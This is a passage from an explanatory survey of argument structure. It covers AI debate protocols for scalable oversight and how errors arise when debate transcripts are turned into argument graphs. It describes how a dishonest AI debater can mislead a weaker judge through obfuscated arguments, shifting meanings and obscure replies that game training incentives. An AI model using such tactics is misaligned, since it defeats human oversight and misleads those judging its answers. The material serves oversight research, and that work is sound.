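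She then adds two parts that the retrieved argument lacked. The first, which hurts her own side, is that Kelley passed a background check and bought his rifle because the conviction was missing from the FBI's database. According to the system, this strengthens eight of the existing pieces. The second is the defence's reply that Kelley planned the attack himself, five years after his discharge. Finally, she sets aside everything from one official investigation, which removes half of the supporting evidence and shows her how much of the families' case depends on that report.

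In a second example, a medical researcher finds 16 pieces of evidence for a redesigned cancer drug and four against it. But 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and the argument depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to patients, which none of the papers states. GroundWork marks this warrant as inferred, so the researcher can challenge it directly. The drug failed in its clinical trial, so a count of supporting nodes would have been misleading.

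These are demonstrations by the system's designers. In their study with outside experts, four people watched a guided tour of the system in hour-long sessions and compared it with their own work. An immunologist recognised every node type from scientific papers. A business executive interpreted some types differently, taking "backing" to mean their own general knowledge and "grounds" to mean a new piece of information that sets off the reasoning. A consultant said that they came to understand documents by sorting them by hand, and worried about losing control by handing the process over, a drawback of software suggestions that late typing doesn't have.

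Vink and colleagues give no figures for how accurately the system extracts arguments. Their examples used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and a model from the same family found only about a fifth of the links in QT30 excerpts. Reports and court documents are much tidier than television talk, so the system may well do better on them. The user can check any piece against its source, but she can notice a piece the model missed only if she knows the documents, as the lawyer does.

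The six roles also suit a single author's case better than a debate. In GroundWork, a rebuttal can target a claim, its grounds or its warrant, but not another rebuttal. If the user enters N2 as a rebuttal of A1, she can't enter the charging reply as a rebuttal of N2. She would have to make N2 a separate claim or use a vaguer link that marks one piece as weakening another.

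## AI debates in which the debaters state their claims separately

An AI debate, unlike a discussion on Kialo, has to end with a verdict, because developers would use the verdict to train the debaters. Several groups have therefore written rules that make each debater split its argument into short, separate claims, so that the judge can rule on one small claim instead of the whole argument.

### Debating one claim at a time

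*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI, describes how they arrived at such rules. People played the part of the AI systems. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges who didn't know the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

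The researchers began with ordinary prose, in which the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. This didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater could ignore questions or pretend not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent asked what "density varying" meant and then asked a new question.

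Under the new rules, a round goes like this:

1. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time. Each has a main claim and two to four supporting claims, all within 250 characters.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the step from the claims to the conclusion.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to her own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
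4. The debate moves to one of the challenged objections. In the next round, one side defends the original claim and the other defends the objection, both with new supporting claims.
5. When the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides who won the last round. That side wins the whole debate.

The team hadn't settled who should pick the objection in step 4. To be cautious, they let the dishonest debater do it.

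The claims and objections are still prose, and the judge can read the earlier rounds for context. The only recorded structure is which claim an objection targets, whether the other side accepts it, and which objection the debate follows.

In the bus debate, the affirmative might support A1 (electric buses cost less over their lifetime) with three claims: power is cheaper than diesel, the new buses keep their range in winter, and the depot can charge them. The negative would attach N2 to the third claim, and the affirmative would have to concede N2 or challenge it. If the debate moved to that point, overnight charging would be her main argument in the next round.

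The rules make spreading less useful. A debater who faces twenty short objections just has to mark each one as challenged, because only one goes to another round. The drawback is that the whole debate then depends on that objection.

### Cross-examination and the other rules

Short claims can easily be ambiguous. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the honest side challenged, and the honest side had too few characters to explain the switch.

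The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater can put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of her opponent, taken at the moment the opponent wrote the claim. The copy doesn't know which step she will attack, so it can't adapt its answer to the attack. She may ask several times and choose which answers to show the judge. If the copies always give the claim the same meaning, she attacks the step that fails under that meaning, and if they contradict each other, she shows the judge the contradiction.

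Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine (the right answer is eight), and the debate narrows to his claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". Asked what "between" means, he says above 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim is false. Including 5 would have made the claim true, but he would presumably then have counted 5 twice in his total.

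Developers can save a copy of an AI system at any point. For human debaters, the team suggested asking the question of a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, but hadn't tried this.

In the bus debate, the negative could ask whether the clause about overnight charging refers to one bus or the whole fleet, whereas an annotator would have to guess. If it refers to the fleet, the negative can then ask for the figures.

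Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed further failures in December 2020, with the rule that each one led to.

| What went wrong | Rule |
|---|---|
| Debaters dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Separate claims and objections, with each round about one objection |
| Debaters changed the meaning of an ambiguous phrase | Cross-examination |
| Every claim was true, but together they misled the judge | An extra question that debaters can contest: given these claims, which answer is better? |
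| It was unclear whether a claim counted as "true" | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| A debater could return to the same question for ever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs some of the debater's score |
| Overstating a probability usually paid off | Debaters score by how accurate their probabilities are |

The third rule would matter in the bus debate if the affirmative's three claims were all true but electric buses cost far more to buy. The negative would have no false claim to attack, so it would need to contest the conclusion the affirmative draws from them. The last rule addresses cases where an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance and her opponent says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98% of the time, and whenever it does, the opponent's figure looks better.

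### Flaws that neither side can find

All of these rules assume that the honest debater knows which claim to attack, but Barnes and Christiano found that she often doesn't. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published the factors. A dishonest debater says it has no smaller prime factors and supports this by claiming that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these two claims must be false, but if X is well chosen, neither debater can tell which.

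They don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the argument looks suspicious. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, by repeatedly choosing supporting claims that sounded reasonable and were about as likely to be false as true. They call these obfuscated arguments.

Splitting an argument into claims doesn't help much in finding a flaw, and can make it harder. With three supporting claims per round and five rounds, an argument has 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 claims at the lowest level. If only one is false and the honest debater has to guess at each step, her chance of reaching it is 1 in 243. The judge can't treat a failed search as proof that the other debater is dishonest, because a sound argument of the same length would look much the same. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can check only arguments that are small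 enough to search or that fail only if many of their claims are false.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turn that second condition into a rule. Suppose a claim holds if most published papers support it, and a debater lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of her list, must be wrongly included. An opponent who checks one listed paper at random then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. But if she lists only 50 of 99 papers, a single wrong one could overturn the claim, and the chance can fall to 1 in 50. Under the proposed rule, the opponent wins immediately if he shows that the argument is this fragile. Otherwise he picks a claim to contest at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

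The odds multiply across the levels of a debate. With 99 claims at each of three levels, a complete search would cover 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the chance is 1 in 4 at each level, a single debate catches the lie 1 time in 64, so about 290 debates would give a 99% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can do much better if it uses human judgments only as answers to questions and assumes nothing else about them.

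However, a long argument in which every step is necessary loses even when it is correct. The affirmative's three claims about buses would probably pass, but a proof with fifty essential steps might not. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the judge rules correctly on the last claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the prover lists the sub-claims of her argument and the estimator puts a probability on each. The prover then chooses a probability that she says is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding one. The estimator can give low probabilities to claims he can't check.

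He can do the same to a correct argument, so the prover needs an argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of this condition after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper. Their guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, while Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question.

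### An attempt to train models this way

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to hold prover–estimator debates. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into sub-claims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover picked the sub-claim whose probability it thought was most wrong. That sub-claim became the new claim, and the process repeated until a claim was simple enough to check.

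GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged in place of a human. They checked the last claim several times and used the majority verdict. That verdict also labelled the claims above the last one on the path as correct or incorrect, and so decided whether the original answer was right.

Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and later runs used models with three and eight billion. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to give accurate probabilities, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. Neither clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the three-billion model, the first sub-claim misrepresented the original claim, the last one had little to do with the first, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 every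 time.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. They say the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, but they also list tiny models, shallow debates and no reward for splitting a claim sensibly as limitations, and those could easily explain the result. They describe two comparison systems, one of them a debate in which the opponent picks the sub-claim, but report no results for either, so it is impossible to tell whether the probabilities helped or hurt.

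The most useful finding for anyone designing such a format is probably that sub-claims drift from the original claim. If the last claim is unrelated to the original one, a correct ruling on it doesn't show whether the answer is right. Guan and Hou suggest restricting sub-claims to fixed types such as "quote evidence" and "contradiction", much as IBIS does with its entries.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

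Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, keep the separate claims but drop the contest. Two models answer a multiple-choice question independently, each with a few steps of reasoning. If their answers differ, they exchange messages for up to five turns. In every turn, each model reads the other's latest position and fills in a form with four fields:

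- an answer, which may now be the other model's
- four to six steps of reasoning
- a list of conflicts, with the issue, which side has the stronger argument (or a tie) and an explanation
- its confidence: low, medium or high

The exchange stops when the answers match. If they still differ after five turns, the judge makes the final decision. By then the models have at least narrowed the dispute, ideally to what Jiang and colleagues call the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question behind the disagreement. The judge's prompt that they print includes each model's final answer and reasoning but not the list of conflicts, so the list seems to be mainly for the models.

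In one of their examples, the goal is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 found (3 + 3/7) × 7, so it chose 3/7 as the correct intermediate result. GPT-4o chose 6. In an ordinary debate, GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds, and it kept returning to 3 × 7 + 3, which uses only three of the four numbers. With the form, it could record that it had lost this point and change its answer.

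The expert-level questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the debaters. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over question sets and judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
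|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Standard debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent arguments, no replies | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat standard debate by 12.9 points on average and in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. But standard debate was a very weak baseline, since a judge guessing between the two answers would have been right half the time. Compared with two independent arguments, the gain was only about five points, and with GPT-4o and Claude there was a loss. Always taking the stronger model's answer would have done slightly better still, though a judge wouldn't know beforehand which model that was.

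### Structure or cooperation?

The new format differs from the debate in at least four ways: the models share an aim, they may change their answers, they list their conflicts, and the judge reads final positions instead of a whole debate. No experiment changed only one of these, so it is unclear how much of the 12.9 points came from structure and how much from cooperation.

On the GPQA questions, Jiang and colleagues also tried telling one of the models either to seek agreement or to resist it. The judge was right on 84 to 86 of 126 questions in every version, compared with 85 without the instruction. Making a model more or less agreeable apparently makes little difference, but all of these versions kept the list of conflicts and the freedom to switch.

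Another test used questions balanced so that each model was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still won 11 of 12 comparisons, averaging about 59% to the debate's 42%, so the gain doesn't come only from a weaker model giving way to a stronger one. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, discussions between GPT-4o and Claude produced correct verdicts only 34% to 36% of the time.

Most of the gain probably comes from letting the models switch answers. They ended in agreement on about 98% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. In practice the models made the decision, which is a good arrangement if the judge is much weaker than they are. The list of conflicts may help them decide well, but testing that would require running the same format without the list.

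The format helped less with better judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each question set but scored about three points lower than debate with the stronger ones. Human judges might gain more from debate than these models did, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

A judge couldn't have spotted the bad agreements from the models' stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues treated "high" as a probability of 0.75 and measured the squared error. A model that always said "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The actual averages were between 0.07 and 0.14 for right answers and between 0.41 and 0.55 for wrong ones, so the models usually stated high confidence whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o also adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, which looks more like giving way than weighing evidence.

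Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason honestly, and say that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for both formats. But Disagreement Resolution seems more vulnerable to dishonesty, because an honest opponent in a debate has a reason to keep objecting. If the honest model gives way in Disagreement Resolution, the judge is left with an agreed answer and will almost certainly accept it.

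### What happens to a claim nobody contests

In the bus debate, nobody disputes that power is cheaper than diesel. The formats treat such a claim quite differently.

| Format | What happens to the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues' rules | The judge assumes there is no obvious objection she would probably accept | Presumed true |
| Li and colleagues' rules | It keeps the answer its author gave, though the opponent could have picked it | Unexamined, but open to a spot check |
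| Prover–estimator debate | It keeps the probability the estimator gave it | Unexamined, with a stated doubt |
| Disagreement Resolution | It doesn't appear in the list of conflicts | Agreed |

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so anything both debaters accept counts as true. If a debate ends because no challenged objection remains, the judge should also assume that she would probably have accepted the conceded objections. The team was fairly sure this last instruction was wrong. For example, an honest debater who expects to win 90% of the time after conceding a mistaken objection, but 80% after staking the debate on it, will concede.

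Their rules also leave some disputed claims unexamined. If a debater challenges three objections and the debate continues on only one, nobody rules on the other two. For example, the affirmative could win on winter range while the dispute about the grid remained unresolved.

In Guan and Hou's version of prover–estimator debate, the checking models label only the claims on the path the prover chose. The other claims keep their probabilities, and no one checks whether these are accurate.

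Disagreement Resolution has the weakest check on agreed claims. The judges were told to confirm that the shared reasoning was sound, but they were models that answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly on their own. If both debaters wrongly assumed that power is cheaper than diesel, the claim would not appear in the list of conflicts, and such a weak judge would be unlikely to notice the error.

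A policy debater who leaves an argument unanswered has at least had a chance to attack it. An AI debater may have looked for the flaw in a claim and failed to find it, and under Barnes and colleagues' rules the judge would then presume the claim true. Only in prover–estimator debate does this failure count against the side that made the claim.

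## Where errors enter when prose becomes structure

The half-sentence about overnight charging could disappear from the record at several points. To turn prose into a structure, somebody has to split the speeches into claims, restate each claim so that it makes sense alone, give it a type, and link it to what it answers. Somebody may then declare which arguments have no answer and combine everything into a verdict. The table shows who does each step in seven of the designs, with "Nobody" where the design skips the step.

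| Design | Split | Restate | Type | Link | Declare unanswered | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy debate flow | Judge, by ear | Judge, in a few words | Nobody | Judge, by position on the page | Judge, usually after a debater points it out | Judge |
| Prompted model judge (Prasad and Nguyen) | Model | Nobody; the model quotes | Nobody | Model | Model | Model, then a program adds up the jury |
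| *Question Time* graphs (QT30) | Annotators | Annotators | Annotators | Annotators | Nobody | Nobody |
| Graph extraction (Pirozelli and colleagues) | Program | Program, optionally | Program | Program | Nobody | Nobody |
| GRASP (Misra and colleagues) | Nobody; the arguments arrive separately | Nobody | Nobody; it scores only attacks | Program | Nobody; the formula gives full strength to any argument without attackers | Formula |
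| Kialo | Users | Users, then editors | Users | Users, then editors | Nobody | Nobody |
| Claim-by-claim AI debate (Barnes and colleagues) | Debaters | Debaters | Debaters | Debaters | Debaters, by conceding | Judge, on the last round only |

In four of the seven designs, a reader or a formula infers from a missing link that an argument went unanswered, so any earlier mistake can look like a dropped argument.

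### Splitting, restating and typing

A program can record a link between two claims only if it has found both. On the QT30 excerpts, the Qwen model that Bhargava and colleagues tested found 64% of the units. If it found the two ends of a link independently, it would have both ends of 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the links. It recorded 22%. By this estimate, errors in splitting the text into units made about 59% of the links impossible to record, and the model then missed about half of the rest. The estimate is rough because a model that finds one end of a link is probably more likely to find the other, in which case splitting accounts for fewer of the missed links and linking for more.

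Written text is easier to split into claims. *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* (2025) breaks down one system's errors on three collections. On student essays, wrongly split and wrongly merged claims each came to only about 2%. On essays with a finer set of types, the most common error was choosing the wrong type, at 24%. On a collection with a less regular structure, it was missing claims, at 22%. Bhargava and colleagues' models seldom confused support and attack, the only two types they had to choose from, so a designer who adds types should expect the wrong one to be chosen more often.

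Restating a claim can change how strong it is, as happens in some medical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. All 98 differed materially from the transcript, with an average of about 11 material differences per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Missing facts were the most common difference, but some notes also turned a tentative remark into a definite diagnosis. Counting omissions as differences is a strict standard, since a good short note leaves things out on purpose.

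The QT30 annotators do something similar when they shorten "I think that A" to "A". In the bus debate, an annotator might restate the charging clause as "The depot can charge the fleet." That would be a much better answer to N2, the objection about the grid connection, than the one the speaker gave.

### Linking

Programs that label pairs of claims can score well overall while recording hardly any attacks. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, a small model trained on annotated essays had the highest F1 of any method tested for recognising pairs with no link (0.80), but only 0.07 for attacks. The best method for attacks reached 0.43, on only 42 cases. Unlinked pairs are so common that labelling them correctly raises the overall score more than finding attacks does.

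A program's rules can also exclude some answers. Once Pirozelli and colleagues' program has searched for a claim's supporters and attackers, it never uses that claim as a supporter or attacker of any claim it examines later. This keeps the graph free of cycles. But suppose the negative replies to the charging clause by pointing back to N1, its objection about winter range, and arguing that if winter forces the city to buy more buses, the depot needs more power. The program has already examined N1, so it can't record N1 as an attack on the charging clause. The clause would then look unanswered even if the model interpreted the exchange correctly.

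Errors in one step don't always cause the errors in the next. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses a pipeline that classifies reviewers' comments, groups them and then resolves disagreements. Its early steps were right 85% and 93% of the time. Comments that an early step mishandled accounted for only 16% of the later errors on one path and 3% on the other, measured in words. Improving early steps that are already this accurate won't help much, but the splitting of live speech is far less accurate.

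### Why a drop is the hardest thing to extract

A judge can show that an argument was answered by pointing to the answer, but to show that nobody answered it, she has to rule out every sentence that could be an answer. One missed link is therefore enough to create a false drop, which is a record that an argument went unanswered when somebody did answer it.

Language models also seem to be worse at noticing what is missing than what is there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave models a poem and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were gone. Three models scored roughly 30% to 74%, but nearly 99.5% when the researchers inserted foreign lines instead. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, which models use to look up relevant parts of their input, because a gap leaves nothing to look up. Newer models surely do better on a task this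 simple.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in a task closer to judging a debate. They built 500 pairs of medical notes in which one note was flawed. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact established in the consultation, and in the other 202, it contained an added or altered statement. Language models then scored the notes against the transcript, using eight designs that differed in the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of attempts. The flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%.

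A judge asked "Did the affirmative drop anything?" has a job similar to checking a note for missing facts. She has to know what the affirmative should have said and then find that it isn't there. Drops are probably harder to identify, because a note either contains a fact or doesn't, while people can disagree about whether a sentence answers an objection.

### The arithmetic of missed replies

Suppose the affirmative won a round because of three replies, and a program finds each reply with probability 0.63, independently of the others. It records all three with probability 0.63<sup>3</sup> = 0.25. In the other 75% of cases, the record wrongly shows at least one argument as unanswered. Even with a recall of 0.9, the program would record every reply only 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 35% of the time if the round depended on ten.

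The last column of the table below is for a debate with 20 arguments, of which 18 got exactly one reply and two got none. It assumes the program invents no links.

| Recall | Three replies all recorded | Ten replies all recorded | Share of reported drops that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 25% | 1% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 35% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 8% |

Suppose a debate has 20 arguments, of which 18 are answered and two are dropped. A program that detects answers with a recall of 0.9 would list the two real drops and, on average, 1.8 false ones. A judge who treated that list as final would be wrong about almost half the arguments on it, because most arguments in a good debate get an answer. The models that Bhargava and colleagues tested recovered at most 24% of the links in QT30, so their lists of drops would be nearly worthless.

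If each reply independently has a 37% chance of being missed, adding a second reply to the same argument lowers the chance of missing every reply from 37% to 14%. The grid objection got only one reply, which was easy to miss.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the program overlooks N2, it loses every link to N2. A speaker who hides one answer in a sentence about something else probably hides others too. Suppose half of all debates are easy, with a recall of 0.9, and half are hard, with a recall of 0.36. Average recall is still 0.63, but the program records all three replies in 39% of debates instead of 25%. The rate is 73% for easy debates and 5% for hard ones, so the average is a poor guide to either kind.

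The replies that decide a round also differ from typical ones. Policy debaters have to repeat them in later speeches, which gives a program more chances to find them. But a program that mostly links neighbouring sentences will do worse on these replies than its average score suggests.

### Invented answers

An invented link has the opposite effect of a missed one, because it makes a dropped argument look answered. Suppose the affirmative dropped N2, and the program compares N2 with 20 later affirmative claims. If the program wrongly marks 5% of irrelevant claims as attacks, N2 still looks dropped only 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, of the time. Even with an error rate of 1%, the program would treat about one in five dropped arguments as answered.

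Designers can trade one error for the other. The judge in *From Argument Components to Graphs* chooses "no link" whenever the case for a link is weak, which protects against invented answers but creates false drops. Alfano and colleagues' system links about 80% of all pairs, so almost nothing in its graphs could look dropped. The better setting depends on how the debate treats dropped arguments. If an unanswered argument counts as conceded, a false drop can make a team lose the round. It does less harm if the judge still weighs dropped arguments on their merits, as Prasad and Nguyen instruct.

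### Two errors built into software

Some errors come from a programmer's choice rather than a model's misreading. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had four language models debate 71 motions in six languages and told another model to extract one to four arguments from each turn. The average was between 3.82 and 3.92 in every language, so at least 82% of turns in each language must have reached the limit of four. Most turns had five sentences, so some may have contained a fifth argument that the extractor left out. Others may have contained only three, which it divided into four. The counts don't show how often either happened.

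This limit does little harm in Lai's study, which measures how often later arguments resemble earlier ones, but it would make a record of dropped arguments unreliable. A2, the affirmative's reply in the bus debate, divides into exactly four units, and the last is the answer on the grid. If the speaker had opened with one more claim, the extractor would have had to leave something out. In a policy round, where a speaker may make twenty answers in one speech, at least sixteen would be missing, and the arguments they answered could look dropped. If the limit removed an objection instead, the record would not show that the other side had failed to answer it.

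*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a different fault in its own experiment. Two model judges each chose the better of two answers, A or B, and then debated the choice for up to three rounds. If the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for A. If it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. The program saved neither the original text nor a note of when it had done either, so nobody can count how many of the votes for A the judges actually cast.

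When a very small judge debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision, but some of that gain may come from first-round verdicts that the program couldn't read. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, but the program can't read 30% of its first verdicts. If A and B are equally often correct, the unreadable verdicts count as correct half the time, so the judge's recorded accuracy in the first round is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%. If every later verdict is readable, recorded accuracy rises to 80% although the judge never changed its mind. Yang and colleagues therefore don't credit the debate for the gain. They recommend saving the raw output, whether the program could read it, and the verdict after every round.

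A program that builds argument graphs should store an unreadable link score as "unknown". If it stores 0, a formatting error can make an answered argument look dropped. Lai excluded two of 7,456 turns because the extractor's output for them was unreadable. Excluding them is harmless when computing an average, but in a record of replies, any argument answered only in an excluded turn would look dropped.

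### Checking the record against the words

One remedy is to attach the exact words from the transcript to every claim and link. A program can then confirm that the words occur there, and a reader can see whether the restatement is fair. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that the quoted sentence answers anything, and it can't detect links that were left out.

The record can still make a gap visible by giving every argument a slot for its reply, filled with either a quotation or "none found". Fu and colleagues tried something comparable in the task with missing lines, and the models' scores rose by 36% on average when a marker showed where something had been removed. Fox and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with medical notes, because nobody knows where the gap is. In a debate, the list of arguments shows where a reply could be missing, and an empty cell in a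 judge's flow already marks such a gap.

Every slot marked "none found" should get a second check. A program would take N2, read all the later affirmative speeches, and quote any passage that responds to it, rather than ask whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this change of question on their notes. One method listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each of them. Another put the same procedure into a single prompt. The table compares both methods with the best ordinary judge that gave a score, on the same notes.

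| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, each checked separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Same procedure in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The improvement is large, but both methods still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. The debating equivalent would be an affirmative speaker who talks about the depot without answering N2. If debates behave like notes, such a check would seldom report a false drop but would often miss a real one. A person could check the list instead, since it typically has only a few alleged drops, but people aren't reliable either. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in draft messages to patients, though they did no worse on omissions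 than on other errors.

Checking the arguments listed as dropped won't catch invented replies, because an argument with an invented reply isn't on that list. Somebody also has to check the recorded replies, starting with those that would change the verdict if they were wrong. ARGORA's method of deleting one link at a time can identify these.

### Correction by the debaters

The debaters have good reason to look for both kinds of error. A false drop hurts the side that gave the answer, and an invented answer hurts the side that noticed there was none. If both sides see the draft record before the verdict, each can dispute the entries that harm it. The affirmative, for example, would surely point to its clause about overnight charging.

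A debater might also point to a clause that it never meant as an answer, so the judge should accept only words already in the transcript, without new explanation. She must still decide whether those words answer N2, which is what the two imaginary tournament judges disagreed about. Correction can make sure that she considers the clause, but it can't make the clause clearer. It also works less well when one debater is much weaker, since that debater may not notice what the record has left out.

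### Several extractors

Another approach is to run several extractors and report a drop only if none of them finds a reply. Two extractors with a recall of 0.63 that failed independently would together find 86% of the replies. They would record all three replies in the earlier example 64% of the time, up from 25% with one extractor. However, the result would also include the links that either extractor invented, so false answers would be more common.

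The gain depends on the extractors making different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times and took a majority vote. On a scale where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide, the Qwen judges scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on one set of questions. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. An extractor that missed the overnight clause once would probably miss it on all five tries.

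Lai ran a second extractor on debates over 30 of the motions, and the main finding, a difference between Chinese and English debates, hardly changed. The two extractors did differ in how often they left out the reason behind a claim. Such differences can leave an average almost unchanged, but in a record of who answered whom, each entry has to be right.

### Withholding the verdict

The last safeguard is to have one judge read the prose and another decide from the graph, and to withhold the verdict if they disagree. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that such disagreements are informative. Their fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge reached opposite conclusions on ten notes, and a physician on the research team sided with the fact-by-fact method on all ten. So it would be a mistake to trust the reading of the whole text by default.

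When the two readings of a debate disagree, either could be wrong. The graph may lack the clause about overnight charging, or the judge of the prose may have believed N3, the negative's claim that nobody answered the grid objection. A person would have to check the disputed passage. Agreement is weaker evidence that the readings are right if the same model produced both, since it may have missed the same clause twice.

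Withholding the verdict when the two readings disagree also creates a bad incentive if developers use verdicts to train debaters. A debater who expects to lose could avoid a loss by writing replies so obscure that the readings differ. Counting a withheld verdict as a loss for whoever wrote the disputed passage would remove that incentive, but it would also punish an honest speaker who answered in half a sentence for lack of time.

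## Who controls the structure

A debater can manipulate the record by writing obscure replies to make two readings disagree. Anyone else who helps turn the prose into a structure can also bias the result, sometimes without noticing.

Judges, debaters or software can control the structure through five powers. Three are the steps already described: splitting the speeches into claims, naming each claim and linking it to what it answers. The fourth, where a format allows it, is amending the record afterwards. The fifth is deciding whether an empty slot means a concession, an open question or nothing at all. The table shows who holds the last two powers.

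| Design | Amend | Decide what an empty slot means |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament flow | Judge, sometimes at a debater's request | Judge, under the dropped-argument rule |
| Argument mining | Nobody, unless the designers add an editor | Whoever reads the graph |
| Pairwise scoring (GRASP) | Nobody | Whoever wrote the formula |
| Moderated map | Moderators | Whoever reads the map |
| Claim-by-claim AI debate | Debaters, by conceding objections | The rules, which tell the judge to presume a claim true |

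In pairwise scoring, whoever writes the formula can change the result without changing any links between arguments. Misra and colleagues also tested a version of GRASP that credits an argument for attacking others. In the bus debate with both replies in place, the default version gives A1 (electric buses cost less over their lifetime) a strength of 0.93 and the two objections 0.56. The version that credits attacks reverses this order, giving A1 0.45 and the objections 0.62 each.

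### What each builder can distort

A tournament judge has nearly all of the control over the structure, which she writes on a sheet that the debaters can't read during the round. They can number their answers and ask her to carry a point across, but they can't check whether she did. If she left the cell beside N2 (the grid objection) blank, the affirmative doesn't find out until she announces the result. Even an honest judge who already doubts the case for the buses is more likely to hear the clause about overnight charging as a detail about the vehicle. Prasad and Nguyen's model judges have the same defect, since they list the clashes and name the winner in one output.

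Debaters who write their own entries can number trivial points, much as in spreading, or label a claim to suit themselves. The affirmative could file "the depot is modern and well run" as an objection to N2 even though it doesn't answer N2. If GRASP's yes-or-no test accepted that label, it would count N2 as neutralised.

Moderators can distort a map by tidying it. For example, merging N1 and N2 into a single objection called "problems with charging and range" would make the reply about winter range look like an answer to both.

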